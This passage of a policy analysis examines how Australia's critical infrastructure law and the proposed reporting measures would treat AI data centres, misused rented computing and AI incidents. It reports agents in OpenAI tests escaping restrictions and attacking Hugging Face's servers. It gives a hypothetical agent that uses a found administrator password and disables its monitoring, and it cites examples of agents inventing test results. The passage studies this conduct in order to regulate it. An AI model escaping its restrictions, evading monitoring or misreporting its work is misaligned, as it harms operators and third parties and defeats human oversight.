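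The department does not want a general regime for AI incidents. Ordinary software defects, configuration mistakes, routine outages, model errors and AI problems unrelated to security would not become cyber security incidents just because AI was involved. The definition would not cover a chatbot that gave a customer bad advice or a forecasting model that ordered too many spare parts. The reporting thresholds would not change. The department expects most of the cost to come from one-off work such as training staff and updating procedures.

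The main effect would be on how staff classify an incident in its first hours. This might have mattered in early July. On 5 July OpenAI's responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the internal software service, which had stopped working the night before. If the service had been part of a covered asset and Measure 5 had been law, OpenAI would have had to report by 8 July at the latest. The government would then have known that agents had escaped their restrictions about three days before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and someone outside the company might have asked why the tests had resumed. Officials could equally have filed the report and accepted that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

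OpenAI would still not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face itself. The attack would count as a cyber security incident, but whether a company must report an incident under Part 2B depends on the effect on its own asset. Hugging Face would have had to report the attack if it had operated a covered asset, and it could have done so without knowing whose agents had attacked it. Officials might then have connected the two companies' reports before 20 July.

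The term "cyber security incident" also appears in two other parts of the Act. One imposes extra cyber duties on systems of national significance, a small group of especially important assets that the minister declares privately. The other allows the government to step in during serious incidents. The department says the separate thresholds and safeguards in those parts would not change.

Measure 5 would not change the hazard definitions for risk management programs, which are in the rules and use a different term, "cyber and information security hazard", with its own reference to a person. The Act keeps hazards and incidents separate throughout, and section 8G even defines the relevant impact of each separately. An operator could therefore have a clear duty to tell the government that an agent had run out of control, but no equally clear duty to plan for it beforehand.

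Reporting might still influence programs over time. A company that had reported one uncontrolled agent could not credibly omit the hazard at its next review, and the department would learn which failures were common. But reporting helps only after something has gone wrong. The minister could address the gap sooner by adding compromised, manipulated or materially uncontrolled systems to the cyber hazard definition. This would spare operators the argument about persons, and it would require a change to the rules rather than a new Act of Parliament.

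### Uncontrolled agents and malfunctions

Measure 5 depends on distinguishing a "materially uncontrolled" system from one that has merely malfunctioned, but the consultation paper does not define "materially uncontrolled". Unpredictability alone cannot be the test, because ordinary model errors are also unpredictable.

Suppose NEXTDC uses an AI system to run the chillers at S7. One hot afternoon the system underestimates how quickly a hall will warm up and slows the pumps. The servers overheat and the hall is out of action for six hours. The system used only the controls NEXTDC had given it, and staff switched it off as soon as they noticed. This is a model error and would not be a cyber security incident under Measure 5, despite the damage. However, a long stoppage is a listed material risk, and NEXTDC's program should deal with it.

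Suppose a maintenance agent has to install security updates overnight but lacks permission to restart some of the machines. It finds an administrator's password in an old file, uses it, and turns off the monitoring tool that would have paused its work. By morning every machine has its update, and the service has been down for four minutes. The agent caused much less disruption than the cooling system did, but it would almost certainly count as materially uncontrolled, because it used access that nobody had given it and disabled a means of stopping it. NEXTDC would have to report the incident, because even a short outage affects availability.

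Requiring a report of the four-minute outage but not, under this Part, of the six-hour one makes sense if the purpose of reporting is to learn about threats that may spread. A badly tuned cooling system will probably keep failing in the same way until someone corrects it. An agent that takes passwords to finish its work could do something quite different next time, and copies of it may be running at other sites.

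The second example would be much harder to classify if an engineer had mistakenly given the maintenance agent full administrator rights, so that it did not need the stolen password. The agent would still restart the machines and turn off the monitoring tool, but it would have done nothing that the computer was set up to prevent. The department would exclude configuration mistakes, so NEXTDC could plausibly call this a malfunction and report nothing.

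Section 12N suggests a better answer. It gives the example of an "employee or agent" who exceeds their authority, where "agent" means a person who acts for the company, not software. Having a key to the records room does not entitle an employee to read the records. If the same idea applied to AI systems, an agent's authority would depend on the task NEXTDC had given it, not on what its account technically allowed. Turning off the monitoring would be outside that task and therefore unauthorised.

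That approach works only if the operator has decided what the agent may do and written it down. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the lack of explicit limits on internet use was one possible cause of the model's behaviour, and would have made it hard to say afterwards which acts were unauthorised. The department could define a system as materially uncontrolled if it acts beyond its documented limits or defeats an attempt to monitor or stop it. The definition would need a fallback for operators with no documented limits, perhaps what a reasonable operator would have allowed, so that a company could not avoid reporting by setting no limits.

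## A customer who rents computing power to cause harm

A model can cause serious harm while following its user's instructions exactly on computers that work perfectly, as well as when it escapes its operator's control and does something nobody asked for.

Good Ancestors described such a case in its submission to the independent review. A foreign actor rents chips at a Sydney data centre, trains a model for cyber attacks and uses it against Australian financial institutions. The Australian Signals Directorate traces the attacks to the data centre. The operator cannot quickly tell which customer is responsible, and does not know exactly who all its customers are.

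In that version, from December 2025, the Act did not cover the data centre because the centre did not mainly serve critical infrastructure operators. The charity reused the scenario in February 2026, in *Strengthening CIRMP Rules to Address Artificial Intelligence* (the official abbreviation for a risk management program). This time it assumed that the baseline rules applied, and argued that the operator would still have no specific duty to assess foreign ownership, control or influence among its customers. The later version tests the hazard categories better because it sets aside the question of coverage.

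### Harm outside the data centre

The customer fits the cyber hazard group more easily than a runaway agent does, because a customer is a person or a company, and renting chips to attack banks is misuse in the ordinary sense.

The difficulty is that a relevant impact has to be an effect on the asset, and here the losses are at the banks. The asset is unaffected, since the chips are available, the calculations are correct and nobody has read another customer's files.

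"Integrity" appears beside "availability" and "reliability", so it most naturally means that nobody has altered or corrupted the system. A lawyer could argue that a data centre also loses its integrity if criminals use it as a base, but that reading takes the word in its moral sense.

The attack would count if it reached the data centre as well, which could happen in several ways:

- The customer's model might break into other customers' machines in the same building.
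- One of the banks might store its records there, and the attacker might copy them.
- Other networks might block all traffic from the site to protect themselves, which would cut off innocent customers.
- The government might order the operator to shut down a hall, which would not be the operator's own choice, as OpenAI's shutdown of its research models was.

These possibilities give a careful operator good reason to address malicious customers in its program. But a program written for these reasons would focus on keeping customers isolated from each other, and the attack on the banks could continue even if that isolation were perfect.

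The rules also set no specific control for this hazard. The listed cyber frameworks mostly deal with keeping intruders out, but this customer has paid for access. The enhanced rules of June 2026 list foreign ownership, control or influence as a risk, but they do not apply to data centres. The minister could add a customer check to the baseline rules, but would first have to consider whether it was reasonable and proportionate to the purpose of a risk management program, which is to protect the asset. A check meant only to protect banks would fit that purpose badly, so the minister could more easily justify the check as protection for the data centre's other customers.

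Good Ancestors also complained that a data centre outside the Act does not have to register "interest and control information" about customers who rent computing power. Bringing the site under the Act would hardly change this. According to the Federal Register of Legislation, the duty applies to those who hold at least 10% of an asset, or an interest that lets them influence or control it. A developer that leased a large hall for years might qualify, since a lease is a legal interest in property, but a customer who rents chips by the hour would not.

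### Attacks run through hosted models

The closest documented cases involve customers who misused a model hosted by its developer. In November 2025 Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, described one in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* and attributed it with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to SecureWorld (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and used Anthropic's programming tool to automate 80–90% of the work.

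PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* described outsiders' doubts about that percentage. Some doubt is reasonable, since the figure is the company's own. But it makes little difference to the legal question whether the model did nine-tenths of the work or half. In either case, a customer used a hosted service to attack other organisations, and the harm fell on those organisations rather than on the computers that ran the model.

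Later cases were larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was an espionage campaign that Anthropic linked to the Russian state. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. The attackers took hundreds of gigabytes of data. They took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

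Criminals did even more widespread damage. One attacker broke into a software supplier and took data from thousands of its customer organisations. Anthropic suspected several of the criminals of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. These cases show that the harm in Good Ancestors' scenario is realistic, although the attacker there uses a model of its own. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, so they are not evidence of how common such attacks are.

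### What a landlord, a cloud provider and a developer can see

A landlord knows who signed the lease, how much power the data hall uses and who enters it. If it also supplies the network connection, it can measure how much data leaves. Little of this information would distinguish an attack on a bank from ordinary work, because the chips use electricity in much the same way for both.

A cloud provider has the customer's account and payment details, knows which machines the customer rents, and can usually tell roughly where their traffic goes. It might notice one customer's machines contacting every bank in the country. But it does not normally inspect what its customers run, and many would leave if it did. Hospitals and banks rent cloud computers partly because the provider promises not to look at their data.

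A developer that hosts its own model sees the most, because each instruction passes through its systems. Anthropic used automated safeguards and its own investigators to find 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. In one 2026 case, it could tell that a French-speaking criminal was using ten machines rented from Amazon's cloud division to search 1.8 million phone apps for passwords and access keys. Ten rented machines downloading software would probably have looked unremarkable to Amazon.

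In Good Ancestors' scenario, the attacker both trains and runs the model, so nobody else has a developer's view of it. The same would be true if a thief rented chips to run stolen weights. California and the European Union require some developers to plan for catastrophic misuse of their models, but a hostile developer is very unlikely to police itself. That would leave the data centre's operator to watch for misuse, with much less information than a developer has. If a landlord leases a hall to a cloud company, which rents chips to a reseller, which rents them to the attacker, the responsible entity may be three contracts away from the attacker.

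An operator in that position cannot reliably detect an attack, but it can identify its direct customers, require them to identify theirs, and make sure that someone can match a machine to an account and disconnect it quickly. These steps cost little by the standards of an AI data centre and would have removed most of the delay in the scenario.

### Customer identity checks

Banks must check who their customers are before opening accounts, a practice called "know your customer". The US government has proposed a similar check for customers who rent computing power. In January 2021 President Donald Trump signed an executive order about foreign hackers who use rented American servers. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud providers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security did so three years later in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*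 (2024).

*Know Your Cloud Customer* (Egan, Simon and colleagues, 2024) explained that the proposal would require US providers to identify, assess and track their foreign customers. The government could also ban or restrict dealings with particular foreigners, or with customers in particular countries, after finding that they had abused US cloud services. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) added that the duties would extend to foreign resellers, and that providers would have to report transactions with foreigners that could lead to the training of certain AI models.

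The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, supported the goal but not the method. Its 2024 *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (infrastructure as a service, or rented computing) argued that several deficiencies would make the measures ineffective.

Good Ancestors' scenario suggests this is partly right. Checks would work best while the attacker was training the model, because few customers rent as many chips as training requires and a provider could investigate each of them. But a reporting duty that applied only to training would miss an attacker who trained the model in another country and rented a few machines in Sydney to run it.

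The name on the account may also not reveal who is using it. An intelligence service can set up a company with respectable paperwork, and criminals can use someone else's account. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Even the most careful identity check on that account would have identified the company whose key was stolen, not the attackers.

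Identity checks are therefore a poor barrier against a determined state, but once investigators had traced an attack to one machine, the records from those checks could help them find the account and payment behind it in hours. Even a false name would give them somewhere to start. The checks might also drive away less careful criminals, but if only Australia required them, those criminals could use a data centre in another country and reach Australian banks just as easily.

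### Whether other laws are enough

One reply to Good Ancestors is that infrastructure law exists to keep services running, not to police how people use them. The Department of Home Affairs' *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Bill 2020* (2020), which explained a draft of the present scheme, began with the government's commitment to protecting essential services. An electricity company must keep the power on, but nobody expects it to find out which customers grow cannabis. A duty to watch customers would also give data centre companies a reason to look at medical records and trade secrets that they now leave alone.

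This account is persuasive for risk management programs but less convincing for the Act as a whole. Section 32 allows the minister to give orders to the operator of a covered asset if delivering its service involves a risk of an act or omission that would be "prejudicial to security". That wording does not require a relevant impact, so it could support an order to stop serving a hostile intelligence agency. But the power is slow and awkward. The minister needs an adverse security assessment of the company that will receive the order, even though that company may be innocent. The minister must also be satisfied that officials have tried to negotiate, and must normally allow 28 days for comments.

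Criminal, sanctions and export laws are another possible response to such a customer. Breaking into a bank's computers is already a crime, but police still have to find the attacker, who is abroad and may work for a government that will not hand them over. Sanctions can forbid a company to deal with named people, but the company has to know who its customers are. Export controls mainly concern goods and technology that cross a border, whereas a foreign customer can rent chips that stay in Sydney. These laws would be more useful if the data centre knew its customers, so they complement identity checks more than they replace them.

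The government can also intervene directly in an emergency. The text of the Act suggests that it could use section 35AQ to make an uncovered data centre cut off the attacker, although Good Ancestors said it could not. The section applies to companies connected with critical infrastructure assets and to those connected with "critical infrastructure sector assets", a much broader term for anything that relates to one of the eleven sectors. Commercial data storage or processing is one of those sectors, whoever the customers are, and a business that rents out AI chips would almost certainly belong to it.

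The 2020 explanatory document supports this reading because it described the emergency regime as applying to all critical infrastructure sector assets. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's public guide, *Government Assistance*, mentions directions only to responsible entities, but a guide cannot limit the scope of an Act.

There must still be a relevant impact on a critical infrastructure asset somewhere. Here the banks can supply it, provided that at least one of them has assets that the Act treats as critical. The minister could then authorise a direction to the data centre company if satisfied that:

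- the incident creates a material risk of serious prejudice to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security;
- no existing regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response;
- the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself;
- the direction is reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible.

The company would normally get 24 hours to comment on a draft, but the minister could skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days, and a person who disobeys a direction can go to prison for up to two years. If a direction would not work, the Australian Signals Directorate could disconnect the machines itself, with the agreement of the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister.

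The same reading applies to the charity's story about sabotage at a Tasmanian data centre. If the loss of the model seriously disrupted a critical hospital or bank, the government could probably direct the data centre even though section 12F didn't cover it. The emergency power is therefore a weaker reason to extend the Act than it first appears.

It would not help every victim, though. Assets outside Australia generally do not count as critical infrastructure, so an attack from Sydney on Ukrainian ministries would not by itself justify a direction. Neither would an attack on a thousand small Australian shops, unless it also affected a critical asset.

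Even where the power applied, poor customer records would make it hard to target only the attacker. The government can demand information from the company, but the company has to comply only as far as it can. If it could not tell which machines the attacker was using, it might have to shut down a whole hall, and the minister would have to decide whether that was proportionate when most of the customers using the hall had done nothing wrong. Requiring data centres to keep a verified customer name for every rented AI chip would make a narrower order possible without anyone having to read the customers' work.

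## Australia's 2026 rules on emerging technology and the call for AI guidance

In June 2026, the Australian government added duties about new technology to the rules on risk management programs. Operators of electricity, water and other infrastructure will have to manage the risks of the AI they use and of AI that attackers use against them. The new duties do not apply to data centres, so a company that hosts a frontier model still has only the baseline rules and a short factsheet to work from.

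### The enhanced rules

The enhanced rules began on 10 June 2026 and apply to nine asset classes: broadcasting, domain name systems (the directories that match web addresses to computers), electricity, energy market operators, gas, liquid fuel, water, freight infrastructure and freight services. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program* counted 627 program records in these classes in February 2026, 348 of them for electricity assets.

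Section 6A adds four material risks that these operators must minimise or eliminate so far as reasonably practicable:

- impairment of the asset's functions that could prejudice Australia's social or economic stability, national security or defence;
- compromise or impairment of those functions through foreign ownership, control or influence;
- offshore or remote access to critical components;
- offshore or remote access to business critical data.

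The first of these goes further than the baseline rules because the operator must consider how a failure would affect the country. But it still only concerns the effects of the asset failing, so it would not cover harm a customer did to others using a data centre that was working normally.

Section 8A(2) lists four material risks for cyber and information security. Two are familiar, late software updates and obsolete systems. The other two concern "advanced, novel or emerging technology". Paragraph (c) covers deploying or hosting such technology in a way that could harm the asset's availability, integrity, reliability or confidentiality. Paragraph (d) covers its use against the asset, with the same possible effects.

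The phrase almost certainly includes AI. Clayton Utz lawyers Wong, Steenkamp and colleagues (2026) read it that way in *Australia's Enhanced CIRMP Rules*, and HWL Ebsworth's *Uncrimping the CIRMP* gives AI and post-quantum cryptography as examples. Tarre (2026) reported in *Australia critical infrastructure rules tighten risk* that the regulator also presented the changes as covering AI.

Operators have until 10 June 2027 to deal with the new material risks, including both technology risks, and until 10 June 2028 for most of the other measures, such as a stronger cyber framework and checks on suppliers. If an asset becomes critical infrastructure later, its operator gets the same 12 or 24 months from that date. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *The enhanced critical infrastructure risk management program* states that operators' 2026 annual reports did not need to mention the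 new requirements.

The Federal Register of Legislation labels the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program)* (2026) "No longer in force", with an end date of 7 September 2026. The entry gives no reason, but this is almost certainly routine housekeeping rather than a government decision to withdraw the rules. The amending rules consisted of edits to the 2023 rules. Section 48A of the *Legislation Act 2003* automatically repeals instruments that only amend or repeal others, as a document on the Federal Register of Legislation (2025) explains for an unrelated set of rules. Another Home Affairs amending instrument, registered in March 2026, had a scheduled repeal date in August, according to the Federal Register of Legislation (2026).

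The changes remain in effect. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the 2023 rules as in force, in a version dated 10 June 2026, the day the changes began. Operators must now follow that version.

### Changes between the draft and the final text

The government published a draft of the enhanced rules in March 2026 and took comments until 1 May. The draft is in the Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on the Exposure Draft of the Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program* (2026). Ministers considerably changed the parts on technology before June.

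| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| General material risks (section 6A) | Operators must "consider" two risks | Operators must have a process or system to minimise or eliminate four |
| The operator's own new technology | Deployment, with no mention of harm | Deployment or hosting that could harm the asset |
| New technology used against the asset | Use that could prejudice Australia's stability, security or defence | Use that could harm the asset |
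| Time to comply | 6 months for section 6A, 18 months for section 8A(2) | 12 months for both |

Read literally, the draft's wording on deployment made any use of emerging technology a material risk, so an electricity company would have had to minimise its use of AI whether or not the AI was dangerous. The final text covers only uses that could harm the asset.

The final rules are stricter than the draft on hostile use. An attacker who used AI to shut down one pumping station for an afternoon would probably not threaten Australia's economic stability, so the draft might not have covered the attack. Under the final text, a possible loss of availability is enough for the duty to apply. The change also makes the duty easier to apply, because a water company can assess risks to its pumps much better than risks to the national economy.

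The word "hosting" was not in the draft. Among the nine classes, it matters mostly to companies that run a model on their own servers. It would matter far more to data centres, since hosting is their business, but the enhanced rules do not cover them.

### A grid operator whose AI misses a fault

Good Ancestors gave the government a brief example of what can go wrong when an operator adopts AI. In the example, a system that manages the load on an electricity grid confidently reports normal operation while missing a cascading failure.

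Suppose an electricity network company uses an AI system to monitor thousands of sensors and report to the control room whether anything needs attention. On a hot January evening, one power line fails. Its load moves to two neighbouring lines, which start to overheat. This combination of conditions is new to the system, and it reports that the network is normal. The staff have learned to trust the system over many months, so they do nothing. Twenty minutes later a second line disconnects, then the third, and part of the city loses power.

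Global Shield Australia calls this kind of error a "silent failure". Ordinary software tends to crash visibly, while an AI system may keep running and produce slightly wrong results for hours or days before anyone notices.

The baseline rules cover the example poorly. The main cause was a bad decision by a computer program, although heat made things worse. No intruder, malicious or negligent worker, or supplier failure was involved. A long blackout is a listed material risk, but that listing concerns the result rather than the AI system. Only the general duty in section 7 clearly covers the cause.

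Section 8A(2)(c) is an improvement here. It covers the company's deployment of emerging technology in a way that could harm the reliability and availability of its network, whether or not anyone was at fault. From 10 June 2027, a company that used such a system without a process for managing this risk would be in breach even if no outage occurred.

The rules do not specify what the process should contain. The regulator's factsheet, *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, 2025), recommends that operators avoid relying on AI output for critical systems, keep a human in charge of decisions that AI informs, and monitor the AI system's inputs and outputs for anything unusual.

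Human oversight would not help much in this case, because the system made no recommendation for the person in the control room to review, and the screen showed a healthy network. Monitoring the outputs would not help much either, because the system reports "normal" on most days. The advice against relying on AI output is more useful. For example, the company could keep simple alarms that go off at a fixed temperature, whatever the AI system reports. It could also test the system on past and simulated faults before staff come to depend on it.

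The enhanced rules are much clearer about what is enough for "lateral movement", where an intruder gets into one computer and uses it to reach others. Operators must guard against this hazard, and according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth, the law treats them as having met their duty to minimise or eliminate it if they separate their networks in the way the rules describe. The firm's summary lists no similar measure for emerging technology. The electricity company would have to decide how much testing was reasonable, and an inspector who disagreed would have no standard to cite.

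A company could also argue that a forecasting program it has used in the control room for ten years is not "emerging" technology because it is neither advanced nor novel, even though it can miss a fault in the same way as a new one. That argument will cover more systems as AI becomes ordinary office equipment. The minister could have avoided this problem by naming AI, or by referring to systems whose errors are hard to detect, since they are dangerous for that reason and not because of their age.

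If the system relies on a frontier model hosted elsewhere, the electricity company still has the duty because it deployed the technology. The company can test how the model handles data from its own network, but it cannot inspect the training and may not know when the developer replaces the model with a new version. By June 2028 the company will have to assess its major suppliers, including their access to and control over the asset. But the Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on the Exposure Draft of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Legislation* confirms that a major supplier is one with significant influence over the asset's security, so a developer whose model only gives advice about load might not qualify.

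The government might not learn of the failure through an incident report either, because the department does not want Measure 5, its proposed change to the incident definition, to cover ordinary model errors.

### AI used against an operator

Paragraph (d), on hostile use, overlaps with the baseline rules, which already treat an AI-assisted break-in at a water company as a cyber hazard. Its practical effect is on the operator's estimate of how likely such an attack is. A program written in 2023 might have rated a sophisticated attack as unlikely because few groups had the skill, an assumption that is now out of date.

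The charity Good Ancestors argued in February 2026 that AI gives people with little training access to techniques that used to require experts. It cited a 2025 report in which Anthropic described people with only basic coding skills misusing its Claude models to commit large-scale extortion and produce ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Good Ancestors also said that AI can alter malicious software to avoid detection.

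The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre had similarly warned in a June 2025 factsheet that AI significantly lowers the technical barriers to many steps in an attack. Operators therefore must consider many more potential attackers, including some who previously lacked the technical skill, and cannot reasonably leave attacks that use AI out of their programs.

The stronger cyber frameworks should help a little. Operators in the nine classes that choose the Essential Eight must reach level two, instead of level one, by June 2028. However, the Australian Signals Directorate plans to phase out the Essential Eight within about two years and replace it with a new series called the "Essentials", according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth. Some operators may therefore reach level two at about the time the agency retires the framework.

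Separating networks looks more valuable than paragraph (d). The Department of Home Affairs kept a proposal that operators should, so far as reasonably practicable, be able to run their critical systems in isolation for at least three months while they repair other networks. This would limit the damage from an intruder without requiring the operator to predict whether the intruder would be a person, a person with an AI model or an AI agent acting on its own.

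### Why the rules omit data centres

Many submissions asked the government to apply the enhanced rules to more asset classes. The Department of Home Affairs replied that it chose the nine classes for their risk profile. It pointed to intelligence and public advice about state-sponsored attacks such as Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American infrastructure that Australia and its allies publicly attributed in 2024. It was not considering other classes "in these reforms", but said it would keep monitoring their risk profiles and encouraged everyone to follow the enhanced rules voluntarily.

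Another reason, published by the Office of Impact Analysis, is that other regimes impose comparable duties on some of the omitted classes. The Office's examples are the security laws for aviation and shipping, the financial regulator's standard on operational risk, and a security program for defence suppliers. Some data centres may have to meet the last two because of their customers, but neither is an obvious substitute for rules about a site that trains AI models for sale to the public.

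The government does not seem to have published a reason specific to data centres. The general reason is somewhat persuasive, since past attacks are good evidence of what hostile states want to attack, but it is weaker for a kind of site that barely existed when those attacks happened. The drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf, three months before the final rules, also suggest that what hostile states want to attack is changing.

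Good Ancestors, a charity, had argued that AI data centres met the government's two criteria, importance to other infrastructure and assessments by the intelligence agencies. Whether they meet the first depends on how quickly hospitals, banks and electricity companies come to rely on models hosted in Australia. The charity could not show that they met the second, because the assessments are secret. It could only point out that these sites hold valuable models, data and computing power, which would attract a foreign state.

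Extending the enhanced rules to a covered AI data centre would help most with loss of control. If a hosted model took over part of the site's systems, section 8A(2)(c) would apply without any argument over whether software is a "person". It is less certain that the rules would cover training. A developer that tests an unreleased model on its own computers has not deployed it in the usual sense, and might deny that it was "hosting" it. OpenAI was running tests of this kind on its agents in July 2026, so the minister should add "training" and "testing" to the paragraph.

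The rules would only modestly improve protection against theft of model weights, because level two of the Essential Eight is still far too low to stop a foreign intelligence service. The personnel rules would be more useful, because section 9A(2) makes access by people who are not critical workers a material risk. If NEXTDC rented a hall to OpenAI, this would give NEXTDC a clear reason to address access by OpenAI's engineers, who fall outside the baseline definition of a critical worker. The duty to map supply chains would also make operators examine their dependence on a few chip makers.

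The provision on foreign influence covers only influence that compromises or impairs the asset's functions, and the new supplier assessments cover companies that sell to the data centre, not its customers. The charity therefore expected too much when it thought the provision would make data centres consider foreign customers who rent computing power.

Extension would also not affect a site that the Act does not cover, so Measure 8, the proposed new test for data centres, matters more for a campus like S7. The minister could make both changes. Corrs Chambers Westgarth thinks further consultation on adding classes is likely, and adding them would require only new rules.

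### What campaigners and the independent review asked for

In December 2025, Global Shield Australia asked the government to update its guidance for data centres to explain how the existing categories of material risk apply to training and hosting frontier models, or else to amend the rules to name the hazards. It also wanted the government to prepare a national assessment of infrastructure risks at least every three years, which operators would have to take into account in their programs.

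Good Ancestors wanted guidance as well as the extension of the enhanced rules, and was more specific about what the guidance should cover. It distinguished AI agents that pursue the right goal badly, for example by inventing the results of a security test they never ran, from agents that competently pursue the wrong goal, for example by probing other companies' networks when their job was to watch their own company's. The charity also wanted operators to learn about attacks that make an AI system unavailable, trick it into bad decisions or extract secrets from it. Most of its examples concern companies that use AI to run something else, such as a water plant, so they would be less help to a data centre with a frontier developer as its tenant.

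The independent reviewer gave this campaign some support. *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Slay, 2026) drew on 50 written submissions, 89 survey responses and roundtables with more than 600 participants. Most roundtable participants did not think the Act was equipped for emerging threats. Slay listed risks that the Act does not explicitly address, including attacks that use AI, dependence on AI hosted overseas, data poisoning and AI agents.

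This is good evidence of how regulated companies see the law, but weaker evidence that their programs omit AI hazards, because the review relied mainly on opinions. A hazard that is "not explicitly addressed" may also still be covered, since the rules leave operators to identify many hazards that the rules don't name. But opinions matter if the main worry is that operators won't recognise a hazard. In one poll, 118 of 230 participants found the Act's obligations unclear, and in another, 177 of 217 had experienced problems with its definitions. People who struggle with the meaning of "critical worker" are unlikely to work out on their own that "material risk" includes a model that escapes its restrictions.

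Slay's fourth recommendation was for the Department of Home Affairs to work with the intelligence agencies, industry and others on emerging technologies, and to lead an examination of how AI, quantum computing and physical threats relate to the Act. This leaves open whether the answer is guidance, a rule or a new law. Slay was more definite about guidance in general, recommending plain-language guides with templates and worked examples.

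The government accepted the recommendations in principle. It has since issued the enhanced rules and proposed Measures 5 and 8, but none of these covers how a data centre operator should assess the hazards of a frontier model.

### What the official guidance covers now

The regulator's June 2025 factsheet is four pages long and describes three kinds of AI risk: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and unreliable AI. It defines data poisoning and gives examples of models that invented legal precedents or failed at basic arithmetic. It advises operators to buy from trustworthy vendors, protect their data, maintain ordinary cyber security and prepare for incidents. It also encourages them to consider two AI frameworks, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI risk management framework.

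This is sensible advice for a water company choosing its first AI system, but it is much less useful to a data centre that hosts frontier models. The factsheet treats AI as something an operator buys and adds to its business, and mentions the computers that host it mainly as another possible entry point for attackers. It does not discuss how to protect model weights from theft, how to contain an agent that breaks out of a test, or what a landlord should ask a tenant that trains models.

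The factsheet goes further than the Act's wording when it says that operators must report cyber security incidents with a relevant or significant impact, "including those by or involving AI". The Act's definition of unauthorised access depends on what a *person* causes, so the regulator was reading the law broadly a year before the government proposed Measure 5. An operator would be wise to follow that reading, but the factsheet is labelled as general information and would not bind a court.

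The Department of Home Affairs also planned to release a best-practice guide in August 2026, with definitions and practical examples for both the baseline and the enhanced duties. Data centres could use the baseline parts. In describing the guide, the department mentions supply chains and foreign ownership but not AI.

### Guidance or a rule

The government has already argued against relying on guidance. Before it issued the enhanced rules, it considered leaving the law unchanged and giving operators better advice, templates and threat briefings. The Office of Impact Analysis explained that the government rejected this option because operators would adopt voluntary measures unevenly, especially expensive ones, and the result would not be consistent, enforceable or auditable.

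That reasoning is persuasive for replacing old control systems or separating networks, where operators know what to do but would prefer not to pay for it. It applies less well to AI hazards at data centres. Section 7 already requires operators to manage every material risk, so guidance would explain a binding duty. And if operators neglect a hazard because they have never thought of it, a few pages of clear examples could change their practice substantially at little cost.

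The Department of Home Affairs considers the lists in the rules incomplete. When some respondents asked it to add theft, sabotage and drones, it replied that prescribing every risk was "neither practical nor desirable", and that operators must deal with material risks whether or not the rules mention them. This supports the view that the law already covers AI hazards. It also makes it slightly odd that the rules specifically mention emerging technology for nine other asset classes but not for data centres. A data centre operator could argue from this that the government deliberately left data centres out. That argument is weak given what the department has written, but clear guidance would make it harder to raise.

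Guidance is also faster to produce than rules. The government began consulting on the enhanced rules in December 2025, and operators have until June 2027, 18 months later, to meet even the first group of duties. The regulator could publish a factsheet on frontier models much faster and revise it after each serious incident.

An inspector can enforce a rule without first proving that the hazard was a material risk. This would help most with companies that understand the danger but would rather not spend the money. But it depends on someone enforcing the rule. Participants in the review widely described the Act's penalties as toothless, and some said it was easier to pay a fine than to comply. If they are right, a new paragraph about AI would put little pressure on most boards.

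Companies' main objection to further rules is duplication. Of the people who answered the question in Slay's survey, 55.6% reported overlap with other regulation. The first recommendation was to remove as much of this overlap from the Act as possible. The Australian Logistics Council's *Submission* (2026) stressed that freight companies have the added difficulty of lacking specialist cyber staff and often sharing systems with other operators. If they have to describe the same AI system to a second regulator, they have less time to test it.

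Concern about duplication counts more against a long rule than a short one. The existing schemes that respondents complained about mostly cover privacy, banking and general information security, so requiring an AI data centre to name who can stop a misbehaving agent would repeat little of them. The bigger risk of overlap comes from the government's own plans. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised Australian Standards for AI that would build on the government's expectations of data centres. If those standards cover the safety of models inside a data centre, the department should refer to them instead of writing its own version.

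As a middle course, the July 2026 consultation paper proposes that the Secretary of the department could name published material that operators must consider. According to HWL Ebsworth, an operator would have to read the material, assess whether it was relevant and posed a material risk, and record an appropriate response. The Secretary might, for example, name a report on an incident in which AI agents escaped from a test. A landlord could still record that the tenant was responsible for its models, but it could no longer claim to be unaware of the problem, and an inspector could examine the record.

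Operators in the nine classes may be close to this position already. The Department of Home Affairs expects them to consider government advice on stability, security and defence when they address the first material risk in section 6A. For data centres, the Secretary's power would require amending the Act, which could take a long time.

The regulator could publish guidance for data centres without waiting for that, and include worked examples for a landlord, a cloud provider and a developer that runs its own site. The minister could then make rules from the few measures that proved important and easy to check. One such rule might require companies to keep logs where an agent cannot alter them. A general instruction to "manage AI risk" would be unsuitable because an inspector could not tell whether a company had followed it.

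## Infrastructure laws in the United Kingdom, the European Union and Singapore

Australia is still deciding how to bring AI data centres under its infrastructure law. The European Union already regulates commercial data centres, and Britain and Singapore are close to doing so. A campus like S7 would probably be covered in all three places if a landlord owned it and rented it out, once the pending laws took effect. But legislators designed these laws to keep services running and computers secure, and only Britain is close to adding duties about AI.

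### Britain's megawatt thresholds

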